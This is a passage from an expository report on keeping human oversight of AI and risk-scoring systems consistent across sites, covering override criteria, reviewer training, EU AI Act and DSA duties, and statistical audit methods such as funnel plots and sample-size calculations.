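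Suppose a real system gave unsafe advice 5% of the time and doctors stopped its recommendations at the same rates. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of their overrides would look unnecessary. The overrides would still do more good than harm if an unsafe dose were more than about seven times as harmful as replacing a safe dose with the doctor's own choice. That seems very likely for doses as extreme as those in the simulation. It is less certain that doctors would keep catching 83% of the errors, because they might stop checking a system that was nearly always right, and smaller errors would be harder to notice.

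## Setting one standard of oversight for many sites

An organization that wants the same oversight of a system at every site first has to decide what to standardize. It could give every reviewer the same authority to override the system, show them all the same information, give them the same criterion for overriding, or expect the same override rate from every site. It can standardize any one of these without the others. For example, a hospital group could let every doctor reject a recommended dose but leave each doctor to decide when to do so.

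### Authority, information, criterion and rate

An organization can easily give every reviewer the same written authority to override, but making that authority equal in practice is harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the condition that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career where managers count how many cases people finish, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that reviewers need time to use their authority. If one office expects sixty decisions an hour and another expects twenty, reviewers at the first office have less practical authority under the same policy.

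*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing reviewers the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its known limits when they decide. All sites can use this as a shared minimum, and each can add information of its own, such as a note on a local disease.

The criterion is what must be true of a case before a reviewer should override the AI. Some policies barely specify it. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for planning oversight and fill it in for a system that evaluates job applicants. In their example, reviewers may ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant themselves, but they decide when to do so based on their training, their duties and "their own discretion". Two recruiters could follow this policy and disagree about every applicant. US federal probation has a more definite criterion. According to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications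 for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, officers may override a risk score for listed policy reasons, which include sex offenses, persistent violence and mental health problems.

Some justice agencies use a common standard for how often staff should override a risk score. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006) is a guide for US counties that use a points score to decide whether to detain a child before a court hearing. It warns that the score loses its purpose if staff detain more than 15% of the children whose scores qualify them for release. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* (2015) cites a similar standard, under which 5% to 15% of final assessments should differ from the score, with half of those higher than the score and half lower.

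### Why a common target rate works badly

A required override rate of 5% to 15% suits only sites where the system's error rate is close to that range. At a site where the system is wrong in 30% of cases, reviewers can stay under 15% only by letting at least half of the errors through, and the easiest way to comply is to accept most outputs without checking. At a site where it is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers can reach 5% only by changing at least four correct outputs for every wrong one. Since the override rate depends on how often the system errs, identical rates at these two sites would be a reason for concern.

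The rule that half of the changes should go in each direction has a similar weakness, because it assumes the system errs equally often in both.

A high override rate can still be a useful warning. In a 2005 test in Clark County, Nevada, staff detained 73 of the 115 children (64%) whose scores qualified them for release or an alternative program. They released only 3 of the 192 who had high scores or fell into a special category. Something was clearly wrong, but the rate alone could not show what. The foundation's guide lists several possible causes of high override rates, including vague override reasons, staff who ignore the procedure, offenses missing from the points list, and too few places in alternative programs. Stopping overrides would not add missing offenses to the list or create more places in the programs.

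Reviewers may also change their behavior merely because someone is watching their rate. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers to categorize images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be offered better-paid work. When workers knew the evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only their expected accuracy.

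The workers' fear of looking too dependent on the AI was reasonable. When some of them later rated other workers, they penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. This was a half-hour task for freelancers, so the effect in a permanent office could be larger or smaller. But a head office that collects acceptance rates should expect some reviewers to override more to look independent, and others to override less if they know it wants few overrides.

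### How alike sites should be

The main argument for uniformity is that people with the same case should get the same treatment. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that when a risk tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who frequently followed these recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. If the defendants were otherwise similar, many were jailed only because of which judge they got.

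Cases that look the same in the records sometimes differ in ways that the person handling them can see, but this is a weak defense of these judges' departures from the tool. They often departed from it because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, which the tool had already counted, and reoffending was no lower as a result.

A second argument for a single rule is accountability. Customers and regulators can know what the organization promised, and head office cannot blame a branch for applying the rule. But a bad central rule does harm at every site, and the organization may discover the problem because local staff depart from the rule, as when health workers' rejections exposed the flaw in the fever rule of ePOCT+. An organization can keep accountability and still learn of bad rules if it lets reviewers depart from them and requires them to say why.

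Uniformity also makes records comparable. This is a good reason for sites to log decisions in the same way, but comparable records don't require sites to make the same decisions.

Local variation is easiest to justify where laws differ. TikTok's moderators were right to treat videos about khat differently for Kenya and Tanzania. A central policy can allow for this by telling reviewers to apply the laws of the country a post comes from. Every site then uses the same criterion, even though the decisions differ.

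Language is a better reason for variation, because no list can settle what an ambiguous phrase means. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined how people labeled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They disagreed most often about whether a text was negative or neutral, because indirect criticism in Setswana can read as a plain statement of fact, and the study did not treat these disagreements as error. In later batches, however, disagreement rose for every pair of labels, apparently because some people were labeling mechanically and colleagues were working at different times. An office can reasonably attribute some of its inconsistency to language, but probably not all of it.

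Resources also vary between sites. A county with no places in alternative programs may detain children whom another county would send home under supervision, and a clinic far from a hospital may be slower to refer patients. It would be unfair to blame the reviewers for these decisions, but the log should record them separately from disagreements with the system so that the shortage is visible and someone can fix it.

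Local knowledge is the most important reason to let sites differ, and also the easiest to claim without evidence. The Correctional Service of Canada's review of research concludes that unstructured professional judgment tends to produce more cautious and less replicable decisions than a score does, while structured judgment is about as accurate as the score. An organization can therefore ask reviewers to name any relevant fact the system lacks. If several reviewers keep naming the same fact, it may belong in the system, although Franses and Legerstee found no general sign of such gaps at Organon.

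### Written criteria and shared training cases

Most of the recent evidence on making reviewers' judgments more alike comes from studies of people who label text or read medical images. Few of these studies involve a system's output that someone could override, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight. Many measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

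Clearer written criteria seem to increase agreement. For *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), annotators looked for lazy criticisms in reviews of research papers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.31 with the first guidelines, 0.38 with fuller ones, and 0.52 after the researchers added examples. Agreement among people who had not helped develop the guidelines rose almost as much, from 0.32 to 0.48. This matters for an organization with many sites, where most reviewers will not have helped write the rules. Higher agreement does not show that the annotators were more accurate, however, since they can agree on a wrong answer.

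Accuracy also improved when the criterion was a precise measurement that predicted the right answer. In *Decreased attenuation difference between non-contrast and portal-venous phases of CT*, two junior radiologists learned to diagnose a twisted ovary by measuring the change in tissue density between two scans. Their agreement with senior colleagues rose from kappas of 0.29 and 0.24 to 0.75 and 0.72, and their accuracy rose from about 67% to 81%. With only two readers, the size of the gain is uncertain. The results of *Accelerating the Radiology Learning Curve*, a study of a shared vocabulary for describing thyroid nodules, concern agreement alone because only eight of the nodules were malignant, too few to support firm claims about accuracy.

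Training need not be expensive. In *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, one group of readers received written instructions, another studied cases alone, and a third had hands-on teaching from an expert. Before training, measurements in all three groups differed from an expert's by an average of 3.3 mm. Afterwards, the difference was 2.1 to 2.2 mm. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.52–0.56 to 0.74–0.80. (It groups measurements by patient, so a higher value means that readers agree more.) Results did not differ significantly between the training methods, which is encouraging for an organization that can't send an expert to every office.

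Training may improve agreement much less on harder judgments. *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?* reports on 211 participants in an international online course who judged whether tumors had spread into nearby tissue. After a lecture, agreement (kappa) rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. When the researchers reduced the five possible findings to two, kappa was 0.33 before the lecture and 0.42 after. Kappas for different numbers of categories are not strictly comparable, but reducing the number of findings may have improved agreement more than the lecture did.

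Training can also reduce one kind of error much more than another. *Structured micro‐ultrasonography training improves prostate cancer detection and management decisions* found that twenty readers' overall accuracy rose from 50.5% to 64.5%. Their detection rate for significant cancers rose from 70% to 92%, but their false alarm rate in the other cases fell only from 69% to 63%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases the system is known to have got wrong. Training only on such cases could teach reviewers to override the system too readily, so the training set should also include correct outputs.

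### Discussion, reason codes and escalation

Reviewers can also compare their decisions and discuss where they differ. For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines between batches. They agreed on the type of error in 63% of cases in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. Both were co-authors of the study, so staff in separate offices might not improve as much.

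*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) had a similar but smaller result. Five graduate students divided French citizens' contributions to a public consultation into statements, premises and solutions, and met to discuss the work a third of the way through. After the meeting, their average disagreement about where to divide the text fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Their average score for choosing the right category rose from 0.64 to 0.66, though this score may measure only whether they matched one another. Neither study had a comparison group without discussion, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Neither study shows that discussion made anyone more accurate, either. The Tigray experts' experience suggests that a persuasive colleague can sometimes lead the others to a wrong answer.

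A team's agreement may not last when its staff changes. In the third round of labeling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator was not necessarily wrong, but an organization that opens an office or hires a reviewer should repeat the training cases before the new staff make their first live decision.

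Overrides are easier to compare across sites when every site uses the same reason codes. Ten US health-care organizations offered 177 different override reasons among them. Ohio SACWIS, the state's child-welfare record system, requires a worker who overrides a risk level to select at least one reason and write an explanation before anyone can approve the assessment. Such a requirement may make people reconsider, but there is little evidence that codes alone make decisions more consistent or more accurate.

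A shared list of override reasons can hide disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of the overrides (88%), they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement," "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient," all of which postpone the decision. The list had no option for disagreeing with the advice, although some users disagreed in their comments. A more useful list would have separate options for postponing the decision, rejecting the advice and being unable to follow it.

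Escalation sends some decisions to a more senior person. Under OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022), a policy from Orange County, California, only supervisors and more senior managers may override the score that helps decide whether to take someone into custody. A senior manager must first consult the supervisor on duty, "in order to ensure consistency". With fewer people making overrides, individual habits should cause less variation, but there is little direct evidence on this or on how escalation affects accuracy. If overriding needs approval and accepting doesn't, busy reviewers have a reason to accept, and they may catch fewer of the system's errors. It would be safer to escalate defined types of difficult case, whichever way the reviewer is inclined to decide.

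### Feedback to reviewers

Feedback has by far the most evidence, though mostly from ordinary medical practice. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review, covers 292 randomized trials in which someone measured health professionals' work and showed them the results. Feedback led to an average increase of 6.2 percentage points in the share of cases handled as recommended. The median increase was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline.

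Feedback worked better when it covered a person's own work instead of the team's, compared that person with the best performers or a benchmark, came from a respected colleague, and included a plan for improvement. Comparing people with the average of all their colleagues made no significant difference. Zara's managers also responded more clearly to their revenue score once they could compare it with the previous year's. The trials measured whether professionals followed recommended practice, which is closer to accuracy than to agreement, but the review does not report whether differences between sites shrank.

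Feedback might reduce some of those differences and increase others. After the session at head office, the Organon managers became more alike in the size of their adjustments but less alike in the direction. The average size of a manager's adjustments had ranged from 10% to 106% of the program's forecast across the 21 countries, and afterwards it ranged from 10% to 42%, according to Legerstee and Franses. The share of forecasts that each manager raised had ranged from 47% to 67%, and afterwards it ranged from 31% to 77%. Both results are uncertain, because a few enormous adjustments may account for the 106%, and percentages from only three months vary more by chance. Thirteen of the 21 managers became more accurate relative to the program, and those who reduced their adjustments most tended to improve most.

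Given Almog's results, feedback should focus on which overrides were right, and reviewers should see it before the people who decide their pay or promotion do.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many tools used in hiring, lending and medicine, but not normally software that forecasts sales or prices clothes. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so they may differ between sites.

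The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers, the organizations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The article also leaves them free to organize their own staff and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

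The two articles set a minimum for authority and information that every site must meet, but they do not require sites to be consistent with each other, share a criterion for overriding, or meet an override rate. A company whose offices treated similar applicants differently might still break other laws, such as those against discrimination.

Under Article 14, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so the same police software might need two reviewers in one country and one in another.

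These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, as adopted (Council of the European Union, 2026), moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The Council says technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also mentions the risk that member states would apply the rules unevenly, but this concerns government enforcement, not how reviewers in different offices decide.

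Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, already requires online platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that this wording seems to let staff supervise the process at a higher level without examining every complaint. On that reading, a platform could comply even if its offices reviewed very different shares of their complaints by hand.

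Article 20(4) comes closer to requiring consistency, because platforms must handle complaints in a "non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". If a user's complaint failed at one office and an identical one succeeded at another, the user could argue that the outcome was arbitrary. But the article does not mention sites or specify how much difference is acceptable.

### A company with offices in three countries

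Suppose a recruitment company with offices in Germany, Poland and Portugal uses one AI system to recommend which applicants to interview. The system is wrong about 4% of applicants in Germany, 10% in Poland and 20% in Portugal, where it often misreads local qualifications. If reviewers in every office catch 80% of the errors and override 5% of the correct recommendations, their override rates will be 8%, 12.5% and 20%. The company might divide its policy as follows.

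| Part of the policy | Central or local | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | Central: every reviewer may override without approval | An applicant's chances should not depend on whether a manager is available |
| Information shown | Central minimum, with local notes | Everyone needs the system's known weaknesses, but those in Portugal need more explanation |
| Criterion | Central: override if the system missed or misread evidence relevant to the job | Applicants for similar jobs should face the same test |
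| Equivalent qualifications and legal limits | Local, with head office approval | They differ by country, and local staff know them best |
| Reason codes | Central, with space for comments | Head office can tell a misread diploma from a difference of opinion |
| Training cases | Central set in translation, plus local cases | The shared cases reveal different uses of the criterion, and the local ones cover errors found in one country |
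| Escalation | Central list of difficult cases, local choice of colleague | A small office may have to consult someone elsewhere who reads the language |
| Time per case | Central minimum, which offices may exceed | Reviewers in Portugal have more errors to find |
| Override rate | No target | The rates should differ even if the offices review equally well |

Head office needs to approve the local list of qualifications because an office could use it to change the criterion. German professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favored German applicants even without AI advice. If the German office could decide alone which foreign diplomas count, it might turn such a preference into a rule, and its reviewers would still appear to apply the company's criterion correctly.

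## Auditing whether oversight is consistent

An auditor has to measure each site's catch rate and false override rate, or at least how often reviewers at different sites disagree about the same case, because override rates alone can't show whether sites review equally well.

A sensible order is to set common definitions, check the logs, give every site the same reference cases, have another site review a sample of each site's real cases, flag unusual sites, and only then look for causes. An auditor who looks for causes first may spend weeks explaining a difference that came from chance or record keeping.

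### Definitions and logs

The auditor first defines what counts as an output, a review and an override, then tests the definitions on a few dozen old cases from each site. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a clinician postpones a decision, or when one moderator restores a comment and another removes it again. These need to be settled before counting starts.

For every output, the log should record the system's version, what it produced, the reviewer's decision and reason, a code for the reviewer, the site, and the times when the reviewer opened and closed the case. It should distinguish between outputs that were accepted, postponed, or never looked at. The version matters because sites may run different ones, as the clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda did.

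Sites may not follow written rules. One way to test this is to have staff at every site enter the same decisions on the same ten staged cases. If one site's log then shows four overrides and another's shows seven, the sites are logging differently, and their past override rates are not comparable.

### Reference cases

A reference case is one that reviewers at every site receive and that has an agreed correct answer. Some come from old records whose outcome is now known, such as a sales forecast for a month that has ended. For others, a panel of experts has to agree on the answer. Pricing decisions like Zara's have no agreed correct answer, so an audit of them could show how far managers differ but not which of them was right.

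The set should contain both wrong and correct outputs, since a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score if all of them were wrong. It should also cover the kinds of error that occur at each site. At the invented recruitment company, a set drawn only from German applications would leave out the misread diplomas that reviewers in Portugal have to catch.

Auditors can mix reference cases into the ordinary work of moderators and recruiters. Clinicians see patients in person, so auditing a clinic requires simulated patients, like the mannequins in the London intensive-care study, or written cases. Written cases are much cheaper but only show what clinicians say they would do.

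### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose reviewers at one site catch 80% of the system's errors and reviewers at another catch 70%. To detect the difference, each site has to review about this many wrong outputs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the sites are the same. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). The products in the middle measure how much each site's result varies by chance.

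Wrong outputs are usually rare, so a random sample has to be far larger than 290. The table shows how the required sample size depends on the gap between the sites and on the system's error rate.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Wrong outputs per site | Random cases per site, 5% error rate | Random cases per site, 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 78 | 1,570 | 390 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 5,800 | 1,450 |
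| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 21,800 | 5,450 |

With a 5% error rate, experts would also have to establish the right answer for all 5,800 cases at each site to find the 290 wrong ones, which comes to 174,000 judgments across thirty sites. A reference set of 290 wrong and 290 correct outputs needs only 580 judgments, because the same answers can be used at every site.

Giving two sites the same cases can reduce the number further. Suppose both sites catch the same 65% of errors, the better site alone catches another 15%, the worse site alone catches another 5%, and both miss the remaining 15%. The catch rates are still 80% and 70%, but about 155 wrong outputs are now enough. Some errors are easier than others for everyone to catch, and using identical cases removes that source of variation.

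However, the formula wrongly treats decisions by the same reviewer as independent. If ten reviewers each judge 29 of the wrong outputs, and 5% of the variation in catching errors lies between reviewers, the 290 decisions give only as much information as about 120 independent ones. Spreading them over 58 reviewers with five each raises that to about 240. A site with two reviewers can't do this, so an audit there mostly measures those two people.

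### Blind review of real cases by another site

Reference cases test only the problems that someone thought to include. To check ordinary work, an auditor can take a random sample of one site's recent cases, remove the decision and the site's name, and give the cases to reviewers at other sites together with the system's output. Reviewers who could see the earlier decision might go along with it.

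Some cases should also go to a second reviewer at the original site. If reviewers at the same site disagree on 12% of cases and reviewers at different sites disagree on 20%, only the extra 8 percentage points are evidence of a difference between the sites.

The sample must include outputs that the site accepted, since those contain the errors its reviewers missed. If overrides are rare, a random sample will contain few of them, so the auditor can sample overrides more heavily and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose a site overrides 10% of its outputs, and a second site blindly reviews 200 of the overrides and 200 of the acceptances. The second site disagrees with 50 of the overrides (25%) and 10 of the acceptances (5%). The overall disagreement rate is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 5% = 7%. Dividing 60 by 400 would give 15%, which is too high because overrides make up half of the sample but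 only 10% of the outputs.

Outside reviewers may lack local information that justified the original decision. The files should include any notes the first reviewer had, and outside reviewers should be able to mark a case as impossible to judge from a distance. A panel can then settle a sample of the disagreements, because blind review alone doesn't show which site was right.

### Funnel plots and false alarms

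With many sites, the auditor needs a rule for deciding which are unusual. Hospital registries often use a funnel plot. Each site is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the target, and control limits above and below it show how far a site could stray by chance. The limits narrow as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe the usual version, in which every site has the same true rate p and the limits for a site with n cases are:

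p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here z is 1.96 for limits that contain 95% of such sites and 3.09 for limits that contain 99.8%. Registries commonly treat a site outside the 95% limits as an alert and one outside the 99.8% limits as an alarm. If the overall catch rate is 80%, the limits are as follows.

| Wrong outputs reviewed | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 63% to 97% |
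| 290 | 75% to 85% | 73% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 78% to 82% | 76% to 84% |

A site that catches 70% of errors would look normal after 50 wrong outputs but raise an alarm after 290.

*Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* mentions external goals as an alternative to using the average as the target. For catch rates, a goal seems better, because if most sites miss half the errors, a site that also misses half will not stand out from the average.

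A second, wider set of limits is useful because it reduces false alarms. If thirty sites are identical and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, an average of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 sites will fall outside the limits, and there is a 79% chance that at least one will. Comparing every pair of sites produces more false alarms, since about 22 of the 435 pairs would appear to differ. With the 99.8% limits, the auditor would expect only 0.06 false alarms among the thirty sites.

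Repeating the audit also helps show whether differences between sites are real. *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots* compares deaths at 176 hospitals. Six hospitals lay outside the 95% limits in 2015–2018, but that count alone is no evidence of a real difference, because chance would produce about nine. However, three of the six had also been outliers in 2009–2014, and chance would put fewer than one hospital outside the limits in both periods.

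Funnel plots can also flag nearly every site when real differences in alerts, patients and settings are much larger than chance variation, which statisticians call overdispersion. At the ten US organizations with drug-interaction alerts, the overall override rate was 91%, and a site with 37,333 alerts would have 95% limits only about 0.3 percentage points on either side of that rate. Almost every site would fall outside its limits. Pavlou and colleagues describe two remedies: widening the limits by a factor estimated from the data, or fitting a multilevel model that allows true rates to differ between sites. *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines* draws both the ordinary and the wider limits when it compares how often clinics departed from treatment guidelines, so readers can see which clinics fall outside only the ordinary limits.

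The choice of method can change which hospitals are identified as outliers. Pavlou and colleagues applied the three main outlier-detection methods to data on heart surgery at 41 hospitals. They found three outliers in total, only one of which was identified by all three methods. For a less invasive heart procedure at 88 hospitals, they found seven, two of which were identified by all three.

Using wider limits means treating the existing differences between sites as acceptable, which an auditor checking whether oversight is consistent can't assume. Sites can also differ while staying inside the limits. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, studied 88 Dutch intensive care units over eleven years. Even among yearly results inside the narrow 95% limits, deaths differed between units after adjustment for how ill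 the patients were, with a median odds ratio of 1.13, compared with 1.21 for all results. Some units' death rates stayed on the high side year after year without ever triggering an alarm. An audit should therefore report the between-site variance as well as a list of flagged sites.

### Looking for causes

A flag is a reason to look more closely, starting with the explanations that are easiest to check. The auditor checks the site's data for errors, then its case mix, then whether it runs the same version and settings as the other sites, and then its reviewers' authority, time per case and staffing. The auditor should ask whether the site's reviewers apply a different criterion, or whether one or two people produce most of the gap, only if none of these explains the difference.

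*Laboratory variation in the grading of dysplasia of duodenal adenomas* follows a similar order for pathology laboratories grading how abnormal the cells were in growths from the small intestine. The researchers drew funnel plots of how often each laboratory gave the most serious grade, then checked whether adjusting for case mix reduced the differences. They also compared the three laboratories with the highest adjusted rates and the three with the lowest by type of laboratory, number of reports and whether another laboratory had already assessed the patient. Comparing extremes is a quick way to find possible causes, but with only three laboratories in each group, almost any characteristic could differ by chance. A possible cause still needs to be tested, for example by changing the setting at a few sites and repeating the reference cases.

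Auditors should also visit a few sites in the middle of the range. An auditor who interviews staff only at flagged sites will hear about heavy workloads and vague rules, but may not discover that all the other sites have the same problems.

### How an audit can mislead

Reviewers may recognize the reference cases from an old date, an odd file name or a sudden run of system errors, and people who know they are being tested will probably take more care. Mixing the cases into ordinary work makes them harder to spot. Adding 290 wrong and 290 correct reference cases to 10,000 ordinary outputs, of which 5% are wrong, raises the share of wrong outputs only to 7.5%. The auditor can also compare the time reviewers spend on reference cases and on similar real ones. If they spend twice as long on the reference cases, the measured catch rate overstates how many errors they catch in ordinary work. Colleagues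 at different sites may also warn each other about the cases, so the auditor needs to replace them regularly.

The answers that head office treats as correct may reflect its own view. A panel from headquarters might decide that a post attacking "Woyane" is ordinary criticism of a political party, and then mark down the one office whose staff recognize it as an attack on Tigrayans. Panels should include people from several sites, who answer independently before they discuss. If they still disagree on a case, it can stay in the audit to measure how sites differ, but no site's answer should be counted as wrong.

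Two sites can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers at both sites accept every output. They agree on 100% of cases but catch no errors. If reviewers at each site instead caught 80% of errors and overrode 5% of correct outputs, independently of each other, they would agree on only about 89% of cases. Rewarding agreement would therefore favor reviewers who accept everything. Blind review by another site has the same weakness whenever both sites had the same training or trust the system for the same reason. Only cases with independently established answers can expose these shared errors.

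### What the EU's public records reveal

Outsiders can try part of an audit on large online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, these platforms report the same moderation decisions in two forms, as individual statements in a public database and as totals that each platform publishes twice a year. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for the totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for the second half of 2025, the first period under the template, using all 630 million statements that eight platforms sent to the database.

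The two sets should match, and for some platforms they nearly do. The table shows how many actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
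| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

For actions that began with a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat's discrepancy is reversed, with 1,755,538 in the database and 2,961 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or processes produce the two sets of figures and interpret the rules differently. Rates calculated from Snapchat's figures could differ by a factor of almost thirty, depending on the total used.

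Platforms also disagree about what counts as automated. X was still marking nearly all its database statements as manual, although it often acted almost as soon as a post appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statement as fully automated. Platforms filled in the same template differently, so an auditor should test definitions on real cases before collecting any data.

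The reports also give accuracy figures for automated moderation, which can be high even when a system misses most of the content that breaks the rules. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but 0.15% recall, meaning its system caught almost none of the violations. The figures imply that only about 1% of the content broke the rules, so a system that flagged almost nothing would still be right about 99% of the time. Facebook reported 100% accuracy (after rounding) and 52% recall.

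Platforms are supposed to give these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would help show where reviewers have the most errors to catch. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no figures by language or country.

Platforms publish even less data on the reviewers themselves, and they still break it down by language, not by site. YouTube listed 6,024 reviewers with no particular language and didn't explain what they do. X reported more English-proficient reviewers than it had reviewers in total. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, platforms and regulators met on December 2, 2026 to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the two instruments.

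Outside auditors also examine the largest platforms every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026) introduce a searchable library of these audits and the platforms' own risk assessments in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Davy finds in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that such documents rarely include measures like recall or precision (the share of removed content that broke the rules). Companies already calculate these measures internally by having people judge samples of content, so the problem is mostly that they don't disclose them.

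### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The most tempting public figure is the share of decisions that platforms reverse when users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate".

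It isn't very close, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. In the invented example below, two offices each remove 1,000 posts, and reviewers always decide appeals correctly.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 20 | 10 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 18 | 40 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 20% |

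Office B makes twice as many errors as Office A, but its reversal rate is less than half of A's. B's users might be less confident about complaining when they are right, or more inclined to complain when they are wrong. In practice, a company may also repeat its mistake on review, or reverse a decision that was reasonable at the time because a seller has since sent a missing document.

TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times. That is less than 3% of the 258.7 million actions in its report, and about 4% of the 169.2 million in the database. These percentages are rough, because some complaints probably concerned other kinds of decision, but users apparently left more than 90% of the actions unchallenged. Appeal statistics cannot show how many of those actions were wrong.

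Independent bodies that hear disputes after the platform has refused a complaint see an even more selected group of cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 decisions the Dublin-based body made between April 2025 and March 2026. Where its staff could examine the content, they overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions and upheld 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform didn't supply the content and the user won by default. Counting those defaults would raise the rate to 88%, but they are evidence of poor cooperation rather than wrong decisions. Defaults probably also explain much of Maynard's finding that platforms lost 85.5% of all out-of-court disputes decided in late 2025.

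Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a higher overturn rate of 74% for October 2025 to September 2026. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that this rate covers nearly 5,000 reviewed cases, including more than 1,000 about suspected scams that platforms had left online, where the rate was 86%. Without those cases the overall rate would still be about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the rise. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that moderation got worse, because other changes in who complained, and about what, could explain more of it.

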